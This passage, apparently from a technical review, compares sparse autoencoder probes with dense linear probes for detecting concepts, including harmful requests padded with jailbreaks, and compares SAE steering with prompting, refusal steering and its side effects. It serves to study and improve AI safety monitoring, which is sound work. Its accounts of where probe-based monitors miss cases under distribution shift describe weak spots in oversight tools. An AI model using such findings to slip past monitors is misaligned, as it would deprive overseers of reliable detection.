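score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ + b

and flags a text when the score is high enough. With k = 1, it is a single latent with a threshold. An ordinary linear probe applies the same formula to every coordinate of the activation, so researchers also call it a dense probe.

Sparse probes were expected to rely less on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Suppose the harmless messages in a training set include questions, while the harmful ones are all instructions. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so it can pick up this difference and many subtler ones, and it may then miss a harmful question. A probe with only a few latents has to use the most informative ones. If those represent violence or danger, the probe should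 also work on new kinds of text. A person can also read the latents' descriptions and delete one for question marks.

One weakness of the argument is that question marks may have a clean latent of their own, and nothing in the selection rule would make it pick a latent for danger instead.

### 113 datasets and five conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some are simple, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether an athlete plays basketball. Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a large set of open SAEs from Google DeepMind.

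The measure was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers, including small neural networks.

To compare the methods fairly, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner choosing from a toolkit. For each task, they picked the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the toolkit and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUC measures how much the SAE probes help the practitioner. Picking the best of many SAEs by their test scores would have made SAEs look better than they are, because some would have scored well by luck.

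They used the toolkit method for the first three conditions below. For the other two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | Set-up | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly worse with SAE probes in the toolkit |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No improvement at any size |
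| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No improvement at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe worse |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with translated or altered test texts | SAE probe worse |

With ample data, the toolkit method picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do worse in this condition, because an SAE discards some information and a dense probe can do well without one when it has enough examples. They had expected SAE probes to do better in the harder conditions. There, the toolkit method picked them for up to 40 tasks, but average test scores did not rise. With very few examples, many methods scored perfectly on the validation data, and the tie-breaking rule favoured SAE probes.

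A larger toolkit also makes it more likely that a method will score best on validation data by luck, which could have put SAEs at a disadvantage. However, comparing the best SAE probe directly with the baseline led to the same conclusion. Results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar for the first four conditions, although SAE probes did well on a few individual tasks there.

SAEs with more latents active at once (a higher L0) made better probes, while dictionary size hardly mattered. This is some evidence against the original idea that a low L0 makes latents cleaner. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

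In the "living room" task, a latent that a language model had described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French translations. It did not fire at all on the French phrase. The description was accurate for English but did not include this limitation.

Kantamneni and colleagues checked whether spurious latents explained such failures. For three of the shifted tasks, they had a language model rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions sounded, and dropped the least relevant. This improved the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. On the "living room" task, the latent ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French texts. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which latents would generalise.

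### Early gains that disappeared

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value across all tokens in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose probes had used only the last token, tried max-pooling on a random subset of their datasets. The share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

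That comparison gave the SAE probe more information than the baseline, which still read one token. The Anthropic researchers had max-pooled their baseline as well, taking the highest value of each raw coordinate. But a raw coordinate mixes many concepts, so its maximum means little. A better way to combine tokens is an attention probe, which learns one direction q for deciding which tokens matter and another, v, for reading the concept from them:

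score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + … + aₜ(v·xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the activations at each token, and the weights a₁ to aₜ sum to one and are larger for tokens whose activations align with q. When Kantamneni and colleagues added this baseline and allowed both the SAE probes and the baselines to use either one token or all tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

SAE latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice flaws in two datasets, but they later found the same flaws with logistic regression. They also discuss a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets, and point out that those baselines used only one token. That study also reduced each latent to on or off, which made results worse when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

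### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test on a single task closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

They made the task difficult in two ways. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) to some harmful requests. They also embedded harmful-sounding text in innocent requests, such as a request to count the text's words. The probes had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

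The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latents from the original SAEs did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but did worse on the out-of-distribution test. This is the opposite of the prediction that sparse probes might do slightly worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data.

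The SAEs may have underperformed because DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text rather than real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on chat data that included the model's own replies. This closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single latents came close to the probe's performance. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

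The remaining gap was small for probes with five or more latents, and a monitor that missed slightly more cases might still be acceptable if it had another advantage. But the dense probe takes less computation and left almost no room for improvement. Smith and colleagues had also used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples before training. Otherwise, the dense probe would probably have learned those differences and generalised less well. They thought other methods could also have found the differences, but more slowly. The team cited its results, along with other people's, when it made SAE research a lower priority.

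### Why sparse probes miss cases

A sparse probe can fail because the SAE has discarded the relevant information, or because that information lies outside the k latents the probe uses. To distinguish these cases, Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This probe can use every direction in the reconstruction, rather than only k latents.

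On familiar test data, the reconstruction lowered AUC by only about 0.002. On the out-of-distribution test, it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. The reconstruction therefore kept enough information to classify familiar requests but lost some that helped with unfamiliar ones.

An SAE can lose information that a probe uses even when its reconstruction error is small. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first coordinate represents the topic of the request and the second represents harmful intent. Reconstructing it as (10, 0) keeps 100/101, or about 99%, of its squared length but removes all the information about harmful intent.

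#### Absorption, worked through

An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly and still learn an unreliable latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four artificial features at right angles to each other. One was active in 25% of cases, and another was active in 5%, only when the first was active too. Although the SAE had four latents, enough for one per feature, its latent for the first feature switched off whenever the second was present.

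Call the first feature "starts with S" and the second "the word *short*", and take 1,000 tokens. Then 250 tokens start with S, and 50 of these are "short". The table compares separate latents for the two features with what the SAE learned:

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which the S latent fires | 250 | 200 |
| Tokens on which the "short" latent fires | 50 | 50 |
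| Total activations | 300 | 250 |
| Sum of latent values | 300 | about 271 |
| S words that the S latent misses | 0 | 50 |

After absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" latent points along the sum of the two features. That sum has length √2, so the latent needs a value of about 1.41 on each of its 50 tokens, and the total sparsity penalty is 200 + 50 × 1.41, or about 271. Both solutions reconstruct every token perfectly, but training favours absorption because its sparsity penalty is lower.

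The S latent now fires only on words starting with S, so its precision is 100%. It catches 200 of the 250 S tokens, so its recall is 80%. An interpretability score would barely reflect the missed tokens, because every excerpt that activates the latent contains a word starting with S. Because the latent misses only the word "short", its recall would drop to 50% on a text where "short" made up half of the S words. A dense probe that reads the S direction would catch all 250 tokens, since that direction is present in all of them.

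Adding the "short" latent to the sparse probe would fix this example. But in a real SAE, many specific latents may each absorb a few cases, and a small training set will not reveal all of them. This helps explain why probes with more latents do better but can still fail when the texts change.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent tracked words starting with S with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which would naturally be labelled "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe for the letter, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting this latent to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect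 when they first removed the part of the latent that pointed along the probe's direction. The model was therefore using the S information in this latent.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of openly released ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. No SAE matched the linear probe at identifying a token's first letter. In SAEs with few latents active at once, individual latents tended to be precise but miss many cases, while in SAEs with many active, they tended to catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

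#### Latents that miss similar texts

Absorption is one reason a latent may fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably latents fire on such texts. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many also activated the latent.

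In an SAE with a million latents, most of the latents tested did well. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures. In a blind test, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples.

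The true share of unreliable latents is probably higher than the 6% (82 of 1,347) that Tian and colleagues found, because they excluded rare latents and those that needed a long context. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in their largest SAEs. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Someone who picks a latent for a monitor by its description would have to test it on labelled examples to know whether it is reliable, and those examples could also train a probe.

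#### Concepts with no latent of their own

Smith and colleagues also considered the possibility that harmful intent might not be a single feature or a simple combination of a few. What counts as harmful depends partly on the rules the labellers followed. A dense probe can add up small contributions from many features, which a probe on a few latents cannot do. If harmful intent is spread across many features, the SAE could be working as intended and still be unsuitable for the task.

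This explanation is incomplete, because SAEs also do worse than linear probes when every target is a single feature. In one test on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), each probe had to detect one of the 4,096 most common features. Linear probes reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. Flaws in the SAE alone can therefore produce a gap. It is still unknown how much of the gap for harmful intent comes from those flaws and how much comes from the concept itself.

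### A detector in production

The clearest success for SAE probes is in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a 2025 report by Goodfire on a system it built for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train on real messages, so it trained its detectors on synthetic messages in English and Japanese and tested them on real ones.

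The detectors read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the main model, and classify every token. Goodfire reports that SAE probes lost much less accuracy than the other probes when moved from synthetic to real messages. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, and Goodfire calls this the first known case of a business using SAEs to guard a language model.

The baselines were stronger than in many favourable reports. They included probes on raw activations, extensively tuned attention probes, and a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. The SAE probe beat the other probes on this task but not the fine-tuned DeBERTa, which marked the same share of items exactly and did better when marking at least half of an item was enough. Goodfire favours probes over fine-tuning because a company can add new probes at almost no extra cost to a model that is already running,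 but this is also true of probes on raw activations.

The choice of classifier may also have helped. Goodfire's best SAE probe was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its best probe on raw activations used another tree-based method. A tree usually splits the data on one input at a time, which suits latents better than raw coordinates, which mix many concepts. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, but it did less well. An attention probe on the same SAE latents also did worse than the random forest, so the latents alone do not account for the result.

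Some of the most striking numbers in Goodfire's report are about probing in general. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data. It also cost 10 to 500 times less than asking larger models that performed about as well. Goodfire says the cost saving is the same for probes on raw activations.

Goodfire was surprised by the SAE probes' advantage over other probes and suggests several reasons: a larger shift between training and use than in earlier studies, a smaller SAE, classifying single tokens rather than whole prompts, and the Japanese text. On synthetic messages in English only, SAE probes did not beat probes on raw activations. They did better in Japanese, although that comparison used a different SAE and a different version of Llama. SAE probes were also generally more robust when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled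 some of the training data, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues had not found this robustness on their tasks.

The Japanese result is compatible with the "living room" latent's failure in French because the probes had different training data. Goodfire's data included both English and Japanese, so its probes could select latents for each language, while the "living room" probe was trained only on English before being tested in French.

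This result covers only one task and comes from a company that sells interpretability tools, and no outside group has repeated it. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. Still, the test used real messages, and a shift from synthetic to real data is common in practice, so this result is better evidence than most benchmark results.

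### Autoencoders that keep more of the signal

If SAEs discard information that probes need, one remedy is to train them to keep it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) starts from the fact that two SAEs can have the same L0 and reconstruction error but lose different information. For example, one may blur the first coordinate and the other the second, so each degrades a different probe.

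Deshpande adds a term to the loss that compares probes fitted to the original activations with probes fitted to the reconstruction. Let X be a table with one activation per row and y a list of target values, one for each row. A linear probe trained by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, predicts Ky, where

K = X(XᵀX + NrI)⁻¹Xᵀ

N is the number of rows, r sets the penalty on the weights, and I is the identity matrix. If K̂ is the same matrix computed from the reconstruction, the new term is

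‖KY − K̂Y‖² / ‖KY‖²

where Y holds many random targets. It is zero when the reconstruction supports the same predictions as the original. Because the targets are random, this version needs no labels.

In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, the new term reduced this distortion by 10.6 to 11.4% on new data without increasing reconstruction error. About two-thirds of random targets became clearly easier to predict from the reconstruction, and roughly a tenth became harder. In a separate test on artificial data, specifying which family of targets mattered reduced distortion for that family by 25%.

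This method addresses the loss of information but not its spread over many latents. On one pair of SAEs for a small Pythia model, probes limited to five latents scored about 0.004 lower in AUC with the new method. An SAE of this kind might narrow the gap that Smith and colleagues found between the activation and its reconstruction, but nobody has tested it on harmful requests. Even if it worked, the reconstruction would be nearly as good for probing as the activation, which is available without an SAE.

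*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) argues that sparse methods could in principle do better than linear probes. If a model represents a million concepts in its activations and 100 are active at once, the paper estimates that a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920. Many models have around 4,000 dimensions. A linear probe may still work on its training data by relying on concepts that usually occur together, but it can then fail when concepts appear in new combinations.

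They tested this on artificial data with such new combinations. Instead of an SAE's encoder, they used sparse coding, an older method that searches for the best sparse description of each activation separately, by minimising

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|)

Given the true directions in D, this method was about 97% accurate on new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it still beat the linear probe with up to 500 concepts, by 92% to 83%, but did worse than the probe with many more. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Applying sparse coding to an SAE's own directions did not help much, so the main problem was the directions, not the encoder. This agrees with the planted-feature tests, in which SAEs reconstructed activations well even though their directions were mostly wrong.

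On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding with learned directions averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the linear probe and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. The SAE beat the linear probe on only one task, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. These tests contained no new combinations of concepts, so the predicted advantage remains untested on a real language model. The harmful-intent task would be a poor test of it, because the linear probe was already almost perfect on unfamiliar requests.

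### When there are few labels or none

In all these comparisons, both methods received labelled examples of a predefined concept. Linear probes are designed for that situation, so their better results do not show that SAEs are useless for finding concepts nobody has thought to label.

However, a shortage of labels does not necessarily rule out probes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a case that safety researchers expect to face, with thousands of examples of normal behaviour and only one to ten of the behaviour they want to catch. It tested several kinds of probes, including linear, attention and SAE probes, on spam and on dishonest answers. Using all the normal examples, rather than just enough to match the number of positive ones, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty.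 Having a language model write variations on the positive examples helped about as much as doubling their number, up to a point. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so rare and subtle misbehaviour could need more examples.

The standards for a useful latent are different when an investigator has no examples of the concept. A latent that catches 80% of cases would be a poor alarm, but the text that activates it could still help the investigator work out what to look for. The failures described here matter in that setting too. None of the original SAEs' latents captured harmful intent well, so someone browsing them would not have found one that did.

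The comparisons also don't show whether a better SAE would outperform dense probes. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a dictionary of a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, and Smith and colleagues became unsure whether a perfect SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

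## Steering behaviour: comparisons with prompting and simple directions

Steering changes a model's activations in order to change what the model writes. In the best-known comparison, steering with SAE directions worked much less well than prompting, even though SAEs seem well suited to the task, since they supply thousands of labelled directions that can be added to activations. Later studies narrowed the gap by choosing latents more carefully, but none of those described here showed SAEs outperforming prompting.

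### Too little strength and too much

Steering with a latent changes the activation x to x + αm·v, where v is the latent's decoder direction, m its typical scale and α the strength. The strength must be high enough to change the text but low enough to keep it sensible. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose that after the words "She saw a", the logit of "woman" is 6 higher than that of "hair", and each unit of strength raises the logit of "hair" by 2 relative to that of "woman". Without steering, "woman" is about 400 times as likely as "hair". At a strength of 1 it is still about 55 times as likely, so the text hardly changes. At 3 the two words are equally likely. At 6, "hair" is about 400 times as likely as "woman", and the model will also write "hair" where it makes no sense, because steering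 adds the same vector at every token.

Real models follow a similar pattern, though less evenly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 with a latent for hair. At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, as it might have without steering. At a well-chosen strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it only repeated the word "hair". Gemma rescales each activation before a layer uses it, so a very large addition outweighs what the model had computed about the prompt.

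### How AxBench scores a response

A steering score has to penalise both failures. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a benchmark in which a language model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the user's instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

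The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores the same as gibberish. Many responses score 0, so averages are low. For example, a method would average about 0.17 if one response in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0.

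### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Gemma 2. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote texts containing each concept, and the Gemma models' ordinary responses served as examples without it. The methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included near misses, which use a related word in another sense. For example, a test for river banks might include a text about a savings bank.

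For steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept, even where it seemed out of place.

The fine-tuning baselines included two economical methods: LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and LoReFT, which trains small edits to the activations. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to produce it. These are the average results:

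| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The detection results agree with the other comparisons between SAEs and linear probes. The task was not very hard, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

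In AxBench, prompting steers far better than SAEs do, and it gained the most from the larger model. A difference of means has a much smaller advantage over SAEs. When Wu and colleagues compared the two concept by concept, the difference of means won 59% of the time overall, counting ties as half, and only 52% at the later layer of the larger model. AxBench is therefore strong evidence that prompting beats SAE steering and weaker evidence that any simple direction does.

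SAE latents steered better than some simple directions. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. This is probably because a probe only has to separate two groups of texts, which it can do partly by cancelling noise. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, while irrelevant variation moves it along (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) makes a good probe because the irrelevant variation cancels out. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept does not do. A difference of means would recover (1, 0) if the irrelevant variation were the same on average in both groups.

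The task also suits prompting, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and it is easy to ask a model to work a topic into its answer. Steering would be more valuable where instructions fail, for example when a user tries to talk the model out of its safety training, but AxBench does not test this.

### Did the SAEs get the wrong latents?

In AxBench, each concept comes from the label of an SAE latent, and the SAE steers with that latent. This gives SAEs one advantage, because every concept has a latent labelled with it. But language models wrote the labels from texts that activate the latents, and if a label is wrong, the latent gets a low score for failing to produce a concept it doesn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the labels tend to describe individual words rather than abstract ideas, and that this explains part of the poor result.

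They tested the objection by ignoring the labels and choosing, for each concept, the latent that best separated training texts with the concept from those without it. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed most of the gap with the difference of means. The average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Bad labels therefore explain most of the weakness in detection, but choosing latents that better matched the input did not improve steering.

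Other details of the set-up don't explain the gap either. Anthropic's researchers have usually steered by clamping, which fixes a latent at a chosen value t instead of adding to it. If the latent's current value is h, clamping adds (t − h)v, which reduces the latent's activation whenever h exceeds t. Clamping averaged 0.088 in AxBench, about half the score for addition. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the version without chat training, but steering the larger model with SAEs trained on its chat version worked no better.

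### Latents that respond and latents that produce

Selecting latents with training examples still meant choosing them by what makes them fire, so it left open whether a different criterion would work better for steering. Arad and colleagues argue that what makes a latent fire is the wrong criterion. They distinguish input latents, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce particular words.

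A latent in layer 8 of the model fires on the word "primary", and its decoder direction also points towards "primary", so that would be the natural label. But turning it up did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent seems to represent the current word, which later layers use to predict the next one. By contrast, turning up the hair latent in layer 22 makes the model write about hair, although none of the words that most strongly activate it are about hair.

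To tell the two kinds apart automatically, Arad and colleagues multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into logits. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the words most strongly activating the latent that are among these 20. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up to ten times its usual scale. They then take the token among the 20 that the model now ranks highest and compute

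(1 − r/V) · p

where r is its rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is this value minus the same value without steering. The "primary" latent has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005, while the hair latent scores 0 and 0.81. Few latents score high on both. High input scores are typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones, while latents in the middle mostly score low on both.

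They then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, keeping only latents above a given output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
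| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result, but their SAEs scored well above that result even before filtering. The strictest filter raised their unfiltered steering scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Even with that filter, SAEs reached only about half of prompting's score.

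Arad and colleagues suggest that the higher starting point came from different instructions or an unstable judge. They used another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and also calculated the score differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each response and then averages, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test responses and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one response has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but lacks the concept, with 0, 2 and 2. In AxBench both score 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 1.2, although neither response was a success. Averaging first never lowers the score and often raises it. The baselines in the table are AxBench's published figures, so the claim that filtered SAEs caught up with ReFT-r1 and LoRA is uncertain.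 The gain from filtering is more reliable, because the scores with and without filtering came from the same procedure.

The filter raises the average by dropping latents, along with their concepts, whereas the baselines were tested on all 500 concepts. In a wider sample, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. Someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may find that its only latent has been removed. The output score also measures a boost to specific words, so it suits a concept like hair better than it would suit one like honesty.

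Wang and colleagues, who found only a weak link between interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs, proposed a selection rule that does not depend on particular words. They turn up one latent and measure the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. The latents that change it most, in either direction, become candidates. In tests on two Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, this rule improved steering scores by a further 53% on average over selection by output score. They also kept whichever group of candidates steered best for each SAE, which may have inflated the gain. The results for both selection rules suggest that it helps to choose a latent for steering by briefly trying it out rather than relying on its description.

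### Better labels and other models

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs, starting from human-written labels. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A latent matched a tag such as "baseball" if it fired on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely did so in other posts. They kept tags with at least 50 posts, applied a mild output-score filter and took the 50 best matches.

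On several forums, latents chosen in this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising because matching latents to examples had not helped in AxBench. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the benefit did not come only from clearer labels. Topics that people discuss often may simply have better latents.

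Prompting still scored higher, and its score also improved, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical Neuronpedia label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but Jørgensen and Hansen compared their latents with LoRA's published AxBench score instead of training it on the new topics. They also used only topics for which the SAE had a good latent. Their method needs tagged posts, which would be enough to compute a difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for checking what a latent represents than for products.

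SAEs did much worse than a simple direction on another model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether steering can make the model answer in a chosen language. Its score combines whether the answer is in the right language and whether it is relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a difference of means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. They caution that the two directions came from different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

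The models in these comparisons date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best current ones. Prompting improved much more than SAE steering when Wu and colleagues moved from the 2B to the 9B model. If that trend continues, prompting's lead on AxBench's task would be larger on current models, but results from two small models are weak evidence that it will.

### Concepts, functions and unstable effects

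Choosing output latents assumes that a latent has a characteristic effect on the output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They distinguish value-like latents, which are tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which are tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The term "pointer-like" comes from programming, where a pointer stores a location instead of a value.

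To find value-like latents, they used the RAVEL test, which edits facts about cities. For pointer-like latents, they used four tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. In one, the prompt gives a random string of words and then repeats the beginning of it, and the model has to supply the next word in the string. Latents that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples became candidates. In a task that requires matching trigger words to a label, removing nine candidate latents of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

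Hoang and colleagues then removed single latents in up to 64 different contexts and recorded how all the logits changed. They measured a latent's consistency as the average cosine similarity between its logit changes over all pairs of contexts. A latent that worked as a fixed steering direction would score close to 1. By their criteria, only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents with enough data had one consistent direction, as did 3 of the 239 pointer-like latents. Another 14 to 36% of the value-like latents, depending on the SAE design, had effects confined to a few directions.

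A latent can have an accurate description and a large causal effect and still be hard to steer with, because its effect depends on the prompt. A pointer-like latent that copies an earlier word, for example, has to raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so no fixed change to the output could represent it. Even a latent for France may affect the names of countries in one sentence and the names of languages in another.

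The study measured the effect of removing a latent at its natural strength, and adding a large vector at every token may have a more uniform effect. The study also used only one layer, near the middle of a small model, where Arad and colleagues found few latents with high output scores. Late layers may contain more latents with a consistent effect.

### Side effects

Even successful steering can have unintended effects. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether steering with SAE latents could reduce social biases. Wu and colleagues cite that study as early evidence that stronger steering reduces capability. They found the same in AxBench, where, with every steering method, increasing the strength made responses less relevant to the instruction. Hoang and colleagues cite the Anthropic study because steering also had effects that an auditor would have missed by reading only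 the texts that activate a latent.

Refusal is a more direct safety use of steering. Also in 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified latents linked to refusing harmful requests. Duan (2026) reports in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that this improved the targeted safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities. Constant steering applies to every request, so if one request in a thousand is harmful, the model handles the other 999 with degraded abilities and no safety benefit.

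Some newer methods add a gate, which turns steering on only when the request seems to call for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the results then depend on the gate as well as the directions. A gate is a detector, and linear probes are usually better than SAE latents at detection. To credit SAEs with the result, a study would have to test the same gate with a simple direction or a plain refusal message.

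Duan asked whether the side effects of steering a latent can be predicted beforehand. The study measured stability and collateral spread for 300 latents in each of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is how closely the change in the logits on each text agrees with the average change. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that shift noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan predicted both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a latent's decoder direction is to others and which latents tend to fire with it.

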